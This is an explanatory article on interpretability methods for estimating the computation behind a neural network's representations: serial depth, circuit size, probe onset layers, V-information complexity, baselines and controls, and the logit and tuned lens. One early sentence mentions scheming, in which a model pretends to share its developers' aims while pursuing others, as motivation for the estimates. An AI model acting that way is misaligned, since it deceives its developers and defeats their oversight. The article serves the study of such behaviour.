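# Estimating the computation behind a neural representation from layer depth and circuit size

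## What is being estimated when we ask how much computation a representation took?

As a neural network turns an input into an output, it forms representations, which are patterns in its activations (the numbers its units take on for a given input) that carry information about some concept. In a language model, such a pattern might carry the grammatical number of a noun or the truth of a statement. Some representations take many dependent steps and many components to form, while others take very few. Nobody can read either number directly from a trained network, because nothing in it records which weights matter for what. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, therefore estimate both from indirect signs, such as the layer at which a concept first becomes readable or the number of parts in the piece of the network that produces a result.

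Engineers want to estimate the computation behind a representation so that they can make models cheaper to run. These estimates also bear on an argument in AI safety that scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, would require extra computation. But "computation spent on a representation" has no obvious meaning. Its plainest reading is the amount of arithmetic the network performs, which is nearly the same for every representation.

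### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and much later work has adopted this description. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

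A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Each head works on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The second sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), passes the vector at each position separately through a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

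Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention sublayer has added its part. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector.) Applying the rule repeatedly gives the stream at any layer as the original token vector plus the sum of everything the sublayers have added so far.

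This additive structure puts the layers in a strict order, so a head in layer 5 can use what layers 1 to 4 wrote but not what later layers write. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component deletes it. A head in layer 20 may therefore be able to read a concept formed in layer 4 directly, so the layers between two steps need not do any work that connects them.

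### Reading representations and intervening on them

We claim little when we say that a representation carries information about a concept. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines the representation of a feature as the part of the network's activity that can be predicted from the feature's value, whether or not the network uses it. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if changing it also changes the model's behaviour. The weaker definition is the useful one here because it leaves open whether the network uses the information an observer can read.

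The observer needs a decoder, which is any procedure that reads a concept or a prediction from activations. A common decoder is the linear probe. To train one, researchers collect the activations h of one layer on many labelled inputs and fit weights W and an offset b so that g(Wh + b) predicts the label, where g converts the raw result into, for example, a probability. Another decoder, the lens, converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token scores. High probe accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the network relies on it. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may have picked up a correlate, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

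Finding out what the network relies on takes an intervention. In ablation, researchers remove an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. In patching, they replace it with the activation that the same component had on another input. The rest of the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) then proceeds as usual, and the researchers compare a score M before and after:

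s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced).

S is the set of components under test, and M is often the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. M can also be an internal score, such as a probe's reading of a concept, in which case the intervention shows what a *representation* depends on. It is also possible to intervene on a concept. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues review, researchers fit a probe with direction w, subtract the component of h along w, and see what the model can no longer do.

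A large effect is evidence of dependence, but finding no effect is much weaker evidence of independence, because another pathway may serve the same function. Researchers repeat these interventions over many components to find a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour or an internal score when they ablate everything else.

### The fixed cost of a forward pass

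A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so it performs the same multiplications to predict "the" after "of" as it does to predict the answer to a sum. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that most large language models give every token a fixed amount of computation, however hard the token is to predict. The computation per token does grow with the length of the text, whatever the text means, because of the attention between positions. The operation count in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) lists this attention separately from the linear layers and normalisation, which take the same number of operations per token at any length.

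The main exceptions are early-exit models, which can stop at an intermediate layer, and looped models, which run one block of layers several times. Even in these models, exiting early does not always save computation. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro, a family of looped models with a learned exit, still runs every loop after a token has exited, because later tokens may need the results.

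So total arithmetic cannot distinguish a representation that took little computation from one that took a lot. In a standard transformer, the computation a representation took can only meaningfully refer to the part of the forward pass that the representation depends on. The other components also run, but the representation would form without them.

On this reading, a representation that takes more computation uses more of the network's limited capacity, but no more electricity. The network has a limited number of layers in which one step can follow another, and a limited number of heads, neurons and dimensions that could have served some other purpose. Dimensions are scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one, and all of them have to communicate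 through it.

### Serial depth and capacity spent

Theoretical computer science typically measures the length of a computation separately from its total amount. A Boolean circuit consists of simple gates joined by wires, without loops. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. For example, the parity of four bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Three gates can compute it if each outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If the gates form a chain, where each gate after the first takes the previous result and one new bit, the circuit has depth 3. If two gates take one pair of bits each and the third combines their results, the depth falls to 2 while the size stays at 3.

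*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks. With one processor for each gate, a circuit takes time proportional to its depth, so depth measures only the serial part of a computation, however much work is done in parallel.

The first target quantity is the *serial depth* of a representation, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that the network used to produce it. The second is the *capacity spent* on it, which is the share of the network's components, parameters or dimensions needed to produce it.

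A mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer, attention-only transformers is a small, real example. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C now records that B preceded it. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that records B as its previous token, which is the position of C, and raises the score of C. The second head needs the first head's output, so the serial depth is 2, counting one step per head. Elhage and colleagues named heads like the second one induction heads and found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

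The analogy with Boolean circuits is loose. Complexity theorists define the depth of a function as the minimum depth over all circuits that compute it. The serial depth of a representation measures the steps in one trained network's computation, and training is not guaranteed to find the shortest computation. A circuit can also reduce its depth by using more components. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that any function of n inputs can be computed by a circuit of depth n that encodes a lookup table, though its size grows exponentially with n. They rule out such tables by capping the circuit's size at a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. A low serial depth therefore doesn't prove that a representation took little computation, since the network may have used more components to reduce the number of steps.

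The estimate also needs a unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that one can simply count layers, because it is unclear whether a normalisation operation is a separate layer, or whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a linear one. They instead count elementary operations, and use the count to bound what they call opaque serial depth, the longest path through a model's computation that passes through no interpretable output such as text. A coarser unit is enough for the example below, which counts the work of one head as one step.

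### Readout complexity

*Readout complexity* is how hard the finished representation is to decode. It is separate from the other two quantities but easy to confuse with them, because researchers learn about representations by decoding them.

An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows that a linear decoder can read two features from the same layer even when one took much more computation than the other. They trained a four-layer MLP on 32-bit vectors to output a copy of one input bit and the parity of four others. On held-out data the network reached perfect accuracy on both. Its output scores are a linear function of the next-to-last layer, so a linear decoder can read either feature from that layer. The copied bit needed hardly any computation, since a linear decoder recovered it with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network. Parity had to be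 computed from four input bits by nonlinear steps.

The same experiment is also evidence against judging the capacity spent on a feature by how prominent it is in the activations. The copied bit explained far more of the variance in the next-to-last layer than parity did, though it was much easier to compute. Part of this gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on parity first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

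A probe can also recover a property that the network has not computed. The input vector already contains all four bits. A linear probe cannot get their parity from it, but a probe with a hidden layer could learn to compute it. Barez and colleagues describe such a result as showing that a property is computable from the representation, which is a weaker claim than that it is encoded there. A researcher who overlooked the difference would credit the network with computation that the probe did. One remedy they discuss, minimum description length probing, scores a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy, so it measures how easily a property can be extracted, not just whether it can be. This is a better measure of readout, but it does not show how many steps the network took.

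### Three estimates and an invented example

Researchers rely on three main estimates. The *onset layer* is the first layer at which a given decoder reads a concept above a given threshold. *Prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which the decoded prediction stays the same as the network's final prediction. In networks that can stop early, the counterpart is the exit layer. *Circuit size* is the number of nodes or edges in a discovered circuit, reported with its units and the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behavior. Researchers usually treat the onset layer and prediction depth as signs of serial depth, and circuit size as a sign of capacity used.

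A hypothetical example shows how these numbers relate. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads each processes a text in which a key passes from Ana to Ben, from Ben to Carla and from Carla to Dev, with the hand-overs told in jumbled order. The network forms a representation of who ends up with the key. A head in layer 2 retrieves Ben from Ana, a head in layer 5 retrieves Carla from Ben, and a head in layer 9 retrieves Dev from Carla. Two other heads in layer 5 also retrieve Carla from Ben, and the head in layer 9 needs only one of the three.

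A linear probe for the final holder, fitted at each layer in turn, first succeeds at layer 9, so the onset layer is 9. The serial depth is only 3, because six of those nine layers added nothing to this representation and the duplicate heads run in parallel. The circuit size is 3 heads if we count the smallest set that suffices, and 5 if we count every head that does relevant work. The network runs all 144 of its heads either way, and the circuit makes up about 2 per cent of them by the first count and 3.5 per cent by the second.

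The duplicates also make the circuit harder to find. Ablating either the head in layer 2 or the head in layer 9 destroys the representation, but ablating any single head in layer 5 changes nothing. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time and kept only those whose loss mattered would find two heads that cannot produce the representation on their own.

A small change to the network can change one of these numbers without affecting the others. If the same three steps took place in layers 2, 3 and 4, the onset layer would drop from 9 to 4, but serial depth and circuit size would stay the same. If ten additional heads in layer 2 each supplied a necessary part of the first step, the circuit would grow by ten heads, but the onset layer and serial depth would stay the same. Prediction depth depends on what the network does with the answer, which the example doesn't specify. If the text ends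 by asking who has the key, the prediction might settle at layer 9, or a little later if Carla's name is still competing with Dev's. If the text turns to the weather, the prediction may settle at any layer, and we can't infer anything about the key from that layer.

The concept doesn't determine the serial depth either. A second network might look for the one person who receives the key and never hands it on, rather than follow the chain. It could check all the names in parallel and reach the same representation in fewer dependent steps.

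## At which layer does a concept become decodable, and how is that layer found?

Researchers find the layer at which a concept becomes decodable by fitting a separate linear probe at every layer of a network and comparing the probes' performance. This takes little compute because the network stays frozen and only the small probes need training. But the layer they find depends on the choice of probe, threshold and baseline, and changing the probe can shift it by more than half the network's depth.

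### From labelled inputs to an accuracy curve

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, follow a typical procedure. They start from inputs with a yes-or-no label, such as 1,496 statements that place a city in a country, some of them false. They run every input through a language model and store the activation vector x at each layer. They use 80 per cent of the inputs for training and keep the rest for testing. At each layer they then fit a logistic regression, a linear probe with weights θ that gives the probability σ(θᵀx) that the label y is 1. The fitted weights are the ones that minimise

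J(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [y log σ(θᵀx) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θᵀx))] + (λ/2n) Σ θⱼ².

The sum over the n examples grows when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The sum over the weights grows with their size, and λ sets how much this second sum counts.

Plotting the held-out accuracy for each layer gives a curve, with 32 points for a 32-layer model. Accuracy on the training inputs would be uninformative because a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, when there are more dimensions than examples. Activation vectors often have thousands of dimensions, and one of the datasets has only 500 examples.

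Each layer's probe finds its own direction, so a level curve shows only that some direction at each layer works about equally well. The direction itself may differ between layers. When an input has many tokens, researchers also have to choose which vector to give the probe. Some use the last token's vector, and others use the average over all tokens.

### Reducing the curve to one number

The simplest rule is to choose the first layer where a probe's accuracy reaches a set threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, calls this the onset layer and sets the threshold at 0.6, on a task where guessing gives about 0.5. Dividing the onset layer's number by the total number of layers makes models of different depths comparable. The study also records the share of layers at or above 0.6, which distinguishes concepts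 that are decodable in many layers from those that are decodable in only a few.

Other studies report the layer where the curve peaks, but that layer is not very informative once the curve has flattened out. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for hallucinated answers do best near block 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of about 0.91 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On an artificial benchmark the peak moves to block 28, but only because several late blocks tie at 1.000.

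A third kind of rule picks the layer where accuracy rises sharply. Jin and colleagues define a "jumping point" as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. A curve that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.04 has no jumping point, although its concept ends up just as readable. They also define a "converging point", where accuracy changes by less than 3 per cent from one layer to the next. Their formula takes the *last* such layer, which on a long plateau would be the end of the network, but the early converging points in their results fit the start of the plateau better.

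Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the steepest rise, though over training steps. For a score M measured at steps t₁, t₂ and so on, they pick the interval with the largest value of

(M(tᵢ₊₁) − M(tᵢ)) / (log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ).

Layers are evenly spaced, so applying the same idea to depth means picking the two neighbouring layers with the largest gain between them. This needs no threshold, but if the curve is nearly flat, noise can determine which pair is picked. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes a transition region, rather than a single layer, in which classes become "rapidly and stably separable".

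### An average over all layers

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) use the whole curve of decodability across layers. Their score is based on V-information, which measures how much information a limited decoder can extract from a signal.

The usual measure, Shannon's mutual information, assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. Encrypting an image doesn't change the mutual information between the image and its contents, since anyone with the key could undo the encryption. For the same reason, mutual information can't show where in a network a feature forms. The pixels already determine every feature the network will compute from them, and later layers can only lose information about the input.

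V-information replaces the unlimited decoder with a chosen family V of decoders. Let z be the value of a feature and x the signal. Fel and colleagues write

H_V(z) = inf over η in V of E[−log η(∅; z)],

H_V(z | x) = inf over η in V of E[−log η(x; z)],

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x).

Here η(x; z) is the probability (or density) that a decoder η assigns to the value z given the input x, and ∅ means no input. H_V(z) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family V can reach without x, and H_V(z | x) is the lowest any of them can reach with x. The difference measures how much x helps decoders in V predict z. If V contains every possible function, this difference equals the Shannon mutual information between x and z.

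Fel and colleagues take V to be a class of linear probes, for which the V-information has an exact formula. Writing fₗ(x) for the activations at layer l of n, they define the complexity of a feature as

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σₗ I_V(fₗ(x) → z).

A higher K means a more complex feature. A feature that a linear probe can read at every layer has a high average and so a low K, while one that appears only at the end has a high K. One sentence in the preprint by Fel and colleagues, repeated in the conference version, mistakenly reverses this by linking a higher score to a readily accessible feature. The rest of the paper follows the formula.

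If the V-information is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a feature jumps from 0 to 1 at layer m and stays there, then K = (m − 1)/n. This is simply the share of layers before the onset. For other curves K and the onset layer can disagree, as three invented curves for a four-layer network show:

| Rule | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer at 0.75 or above | 3 | none | 1 |
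| First layer at 0.4 or above | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Steepest rise | layers 2 to 3 | none | none |
| K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each curve adds up to 2, so its mean and K are both 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, only the rising curve has a late onset, and the flat curve has none. With a threshold of 0.4, the flat curve has its onset at layer 1. The falling curve belongs to a feature that was readable from the start and then faded, but its K is the same as that of a feature that took three layers to form.

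Fel and colleagues acknowledge that K also depends on an assumption. They want to know how much information a linear decoder could get after the *best possible* computation of l layers, but they can only measure how much it gets after the first l layers of the actual network. The two are equal only if every layer makes the feature as linearly decodable as it can. They find this reasonable because a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by the final layer. But training optimizes for separability only there, so a middle layer may encode a feature in a form that the next layer can use but a linear probe can't decode. K would then overstate the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues concede that the assumption clearly fails early in training.

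### Ten thousand features in an image classifier

Fel and colleagues applied the score to a ResNet50, a widely used image network, which they trained on the ImageNet photograph collection for 90 epochs (passes through the data) to an accuracy of 78.9 per cent. They approximated each activation vector in the next-to-last layer as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with no negative weights. They counted each of the dictionary's 10,000 directions as a feature, which gave about five times as many features as the layer has neurons. They then computed K for each feature on 20,000 validation images, grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30 of them.

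The simple clusters respond to colours such as those of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and, less predictably, watermarks. Clusters of intermediate complexity respond to poor image quality, trademarks and parts of people, even though ImageNet has no class for humans. The most complex clusters respond to structured shapes such as ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a copy of its input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. For the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features, Fel and colleagues measured how closely the copy and the added output each resemble the final feature. For simple features, the copy already carries nearly all the information after about the third block, and later blocks change it little. Complex features build up gradually in both parts. This supports reading K as a sign of how much computation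 a feature took, at least at the two extremes.

Complex features also tend to appear later in training. For each final feature, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could decode it from the next-to-last layer at every earlier epoch, and averaged the results as for K. The resulting score correlates with K at nearly 0.5, which leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained. Part of the correlation may come from how the two scores are calculated, because a feature that is hard to decode linearly even in the finished network scores high on both.

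They measured a feature's importance as its average contribution to a class score, which is the feature's value times the slope of the score with respect to that value. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity, but by the end of training the important features were mostly simple. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the most important 1 per cent fell. This fall in K may mean that the network computes those features in fewer steps, or only that it has come to store them in a more linear form. The first explanation relies on the assumption about linear decodability at the stage where that assumption is weakest.

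Fel and colleagues also report that K correlates with an older, redundancy-based complexity measure, which merges similar neurons until the differences between them grow too large. All these results come from a single network.

### Concept depth in language models

Jin and colleagues introduced the term "concept depth" for the idea that language models acquire harder concepts in deeper layers. They probed nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 18 to 40 layers, on nine datasets. Probes on a dataset of statements about cities quickly approached perfect accuracy. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, never stayed reliably above 0.7. On both reasoning datasets, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

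The link between how early a concept becomes decodable and how difficult it is is weaker than the term "easy" suggests. Jin and colleagues also measured how often three newer models answered each dataset correctly when asked directly. The models scored 65 per cent on CommonClaim (general-knowledge statements), 66 on Sarcasm (headlines), 70 on StrategyQA and 71 on CounterFact (true and false factual claims). Yet Jin and colleagues class CommonClaim and Sarcasm as easy and the other two as complex, because of the shape of the probe curves. If a concept counts as easy because it is decodable early, then the finding that easy concepts appear early is partly true by definition.

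Jin and colleagues also found that larger models in a family tend to converge earlier, with exceptions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered this prediction and did not confirm it. The study used probes on the prompt's activations to predict whether a model's answers would vary a lot or a little in meaning. Over 24 combinations of model and task, the correlation between onset and number of parameters was −0.22, which is in the predicted direction, but the confidence interval ran from −0.56 to 0.21. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, and the study probed for a model's uncertainty rather than the concepts that Jin and colleagues probed.

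Different concepts have differently shaped curves within one model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which also traces circuits back from probes, reports that truthfulness is most readable in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, while toxicity and sentiment consolidate later. The curve for reasoning falls below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15. The study suggests that linking several facts takes deeper computation, but a curve alone can't show that.

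Some concepts are already decodable at the first layer. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) probed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, for 24 Python constructs such as loops and imports. For each construct, it compared prompts that use the construct with prompts where its keyword only appears in a string, comment or variable name. Linear probes distinguished the two with 97.6 to 99.7 per cent accuracy at every one of the 28 layers. Any threshold up to 97 per cent puts the onset of all 24 constructs at the first layer, so onset can't rank them. The earliest probes may be detecting only a quotation mark or comment sign near the keyword.

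Wilam's other measure gives a different result for the same model. He took the neurons that fire whenever a construct is present and calculated the share that do not fire for the keyword alone. In Qwen this share peaks around layer 19 for Python and 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek-Coder, a model of similar size, it peaks at layers 6 to 7 for both languages. The two models largely agree on which constructs have many such neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67, but not on the layers where the share peaks. The layer found in one model is therefore little guide to the concept in general.

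Probe accuracy does not always rise with depth, either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the token at a position from the activation there. Token identity is easy to decode in the earliest layers and hardest to decode around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovers before falling again near the end. Token identity requires no computation because it is the input, and a threshold rule correctly places its onset at the start. K makes it look more complex than it is, because the dip in the middle lowers the average.

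When Rizwan and colleagues tested layers on a standard collection of sentence-embedding tasks, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dropped in the middle layers, where the wording also fades. Ranking scores stayed level, and clustering improved unevenly, so meaning doesn't consistently become easier to read as the wording fades. If the threshold for decodability were high enough to exclude the early rise on the tasks where scores drop, the measured onset would be late, even though much of the information was there before the drop.

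### What moves the onset when the computation stays the same

The onset layer can vary with how it is measured, even when the network and its inputs, and therefore its computation, are fixed. The threshold has the most obvious effect, as the invented curves showed. No single threshold is correct, so it is safest to report the whole curve, or the onset at several thresholds.

The probe's capacity can matter more. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small MLP probe detects the next item of a sequence at layer 1 of a language model, while a linear readout doesn't detect it until layer 19, a gap of 69 per cent of the model's depth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the linear readout is a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer and isn't trained for the task. The accuracy threshold for detection is also 50 per cent for the MLP but only 10 per cent for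 the lens. The lens's lower threshold should narrow the gap, though, so the thresholds don't explain it. The result is also evidence against extending the assumption behind K to language models, since this model's early layers hold information in a form that a linear readout misses.

A probe may also need to use more than one position. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations while the model is still writing out its reasoning. A linear probe reaches 31.85 per cent accuracy at its best layer, while an attention probe, which can weigh all the positions so far, reaches 87.98 per cent at the same layer. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the answer therefore has an onset with the attention probe but not with the linear probe.

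The onset layer, where a concept first becomes decodable, depends on the decoder used. The next MLP is nonlinear, so it may be able to use information that no linear probe can read. A very powerful probe could do the computation itself, such as finding the parity of four input bits. Two onset layers are therefore comparable only if the decoders match.

A probe may succeed because of surface cues, words in the input that reveal the label. The control is to measure how well a probe does without the network's layers. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does this with the input embeddings of Llama-3-8B, the vectors that tokens have before any layer runs. A probe on the average of these embeddings over a short text detects the concept of ambition with 87 per cent accuracy. This method fails on longer texts, so the layers do contribute something there.

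A baseline can also use the text alone. TF-IDF represents a text by its words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares such a baseline with the probe at the onset layer, and the probe fails to beat it in 12 of the 24 cases. On questions of factual recall, it fails in 9 of 11. In one of these 9, a 36-layer Qwen model with its onset at layer 5, the probe has an AUROC of 0.654 and the baseline has 0.670. The mean onset for factual recall, at about 7 per cent of depth, may therefore reflect little more than the wording of the questions. The Qwen probe peaks at 0.784 in a later layer, so later layers do hold information that the baseline doesn't capture.

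It helps to define a concept as decodable only when a probe beats a baseline. For one of its concepts, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires the probe to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement shows why a fixed accuracy threshold isn't enough. Always guessing the more common answer gives 66.9 per cent accuracy, a baseline that uses only the last word before the verb gets 84.7 per cent, and the probe reaches about 93 per cent. A probe could therefore pass an 80 per cent threshold using only the last word, even if the network didn't track the subject.

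A probe can decode a concept even from an untrained network, because random layers also spread and mix their inputs. This is why the copied bit in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues was readable from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accounts for this effect by comparing the language model BERT, on each task, with 100 versions that keep the trained input embeddings but have random weights in the transformer layers. The relevant measure is how much better the probe does on the real model than on the random versions. Comparing the probe with guessing would not separate what the layers computed from what the embeddings already contained.

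An untrained control can greatly change the size of the effect that a researcher reports, and it can also change the layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs that Pythia-70M has memorised certain texts. The gap in probe accuracy averages 0.323 over the trained model's layers, compared with 0.188 for a randomly initialised copy, almost three fifths as much. However, the trained model's gap rises to 0.643 at depth four, and the gap is largest at a different depth in each model.

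A part-of-speech probe could learn that "table" is a noun and "under" a preposition using nothing from the network except the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation. Each distinct word gets a random label, drawn to match the label frequencies of the real task, and a second probe learns these labels, which it can do only by memorising words. Wang and colleagues subtract the control probe's score from the real probe's score and call the difference selectivity. If the real probe scores 0.90 and the control probe 0.70, the selectivity is 0.20.

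This correction should matter most in early layers, where Rizwan and colleagues found words easiest to identify. Without it, raw accuracy will tend to place the concept's onset too early. Random labels can also help test whether a powerful probe succeeds through its capacity alone. In *Reasoning Theater*, the attention probe's accuracy falls from 87.98 to 28.24 per cent when its training labels are random, so capacity alone doesn't explain its success.

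Networks tend to encode easily computed features more strongly, as with the copied bit. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples accounts for less of the variance in a representation than an equally difficult one present in half of them, and that features with many possible values account for more than those with two.

A weakly encoded feature is harder for a restricted probe to find. Lampinen and colleagues kept only the directions along which the activations vary most. The easy feature was perfectly decodable from two directions, while the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The penalty on large weights in logistic regression also makes weakly encoded features harder to decode. If the two classes lie half as far apart, the probe needs weights twice as large for the same confidence, which makes the penalty four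 times as high. So a probe may cross the threshold at a later layer for a hard feature than for an easy one, even if the network finished computing both at the same layer. Refitting the probe with several penalties and more training data would show how much of the delay comes from the probe's restrictions.

The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape. Ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly, while ResNets encoded shape most strongly, although shape was still the slowest to learn. When the images contained three objects and the questions had two possible answers, ResNets favoured colour and texture as well. Researchers therefore can't apply a fixed correction for the bias.

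### Why decodable does not mean used

A concept may pass all of these controls and still play no part in what the network does, because training can leave information in the activations as a by-product. Wang and colleagues give an example from two Pythia models. The models' predictions come closest to plain word frequencies early in training, by step 256 in one and step 128 in the other. The predictions then move away from word frequencies for the rest of the 143,000 steps, but probes can read word frequency just as well as before. The models may still use word frequency along with other information, but the probe's score cannot show whether they do, because it stays level while the predictions change.

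Wilam tested whether the model uses information about a Python construct by setting the neurons specific to that construct to zero. For imports, this lowered the log-probability of the right token by 0.054 more in prompts with a real import than in matched prompts without one. The difference was 0.007 for random sets of the same number of neurons. Four constructs clearly passed this test. For constructs with fewer than about 20 such neurons, he found no measurable effect, although probes still identified them more than 97 per cent of the time. Either the model doesn't rely on the information the probes decode, or, as Wilam thinks more likely, that information sits in weak activity across many neurons that he did not set to zero.

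Amnesic probing, which removes the probe's own direction from the activations, may not solve this problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that a single removal does not test whether the network needs the concept, because the network can hold the same information along several directions and a new probe may still find it. The study therefore removes many directions, up to 100 in models with 128 channels, and reports the loss of accuracy for each number removed.

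The test can give a clear answer in a small network. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted it in the next-to-last layer. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other feature, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift than the easy one, so a feature's prominence in the activations did not predict how easily it could change the output.

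## What do the logit lens, the tuned lens and early exit measure?

Lenses and early-exit rules find the layer at which a network's final output becomes readable or stops changing, whereas a linear probe tests for a concept that a researcher has chosen. That layer may come long after the one where the network first represents a concept that the output depends on. It can also be misleadingly early, because a common word such as "the" may be the top prediction in the first few layers, before the network has done much computation on the input.

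### Decoding a prediction from the middle of a network

A transformer computes its final logits by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by an output matrix W. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same two operations to the stream at earlier layers of GPT-2 and called the method the *logit lens*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by writing the final logits in terms of the stream h(ℓ) after layer ℓ:

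logits = Norm[h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L)] W.

F(k) is what layer k adds to the stream, and L is the last layer. The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = Norm[h(ℓ)] W.

In GPT-2, the predictions decoded this way move fairly steadily towards the final one, but in other models they don't. If the later layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the output matrix may depend on that vector, which the lens omits. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

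In one example, GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model, processes part of the abstract of a machine-learning paper. The logit lens yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that passes the residual stream through the model's last layer before decoding it. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction is often the input token in more than half the layers.

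The logit lens also favours some tokens over others. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large body of text and compared the result with the final layer's average. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

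The *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)).

The vector b(ℓ) makes up for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A(ℓ) translates the directions used at layer ℓ into those the output matrix decodes. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise the average KL divergence between the network's final distribution and the lens's. Because the target is the network's own prediction, including its mistakes, training rewards the lens less than an ordinary probe for learning things that the network doesn't use.

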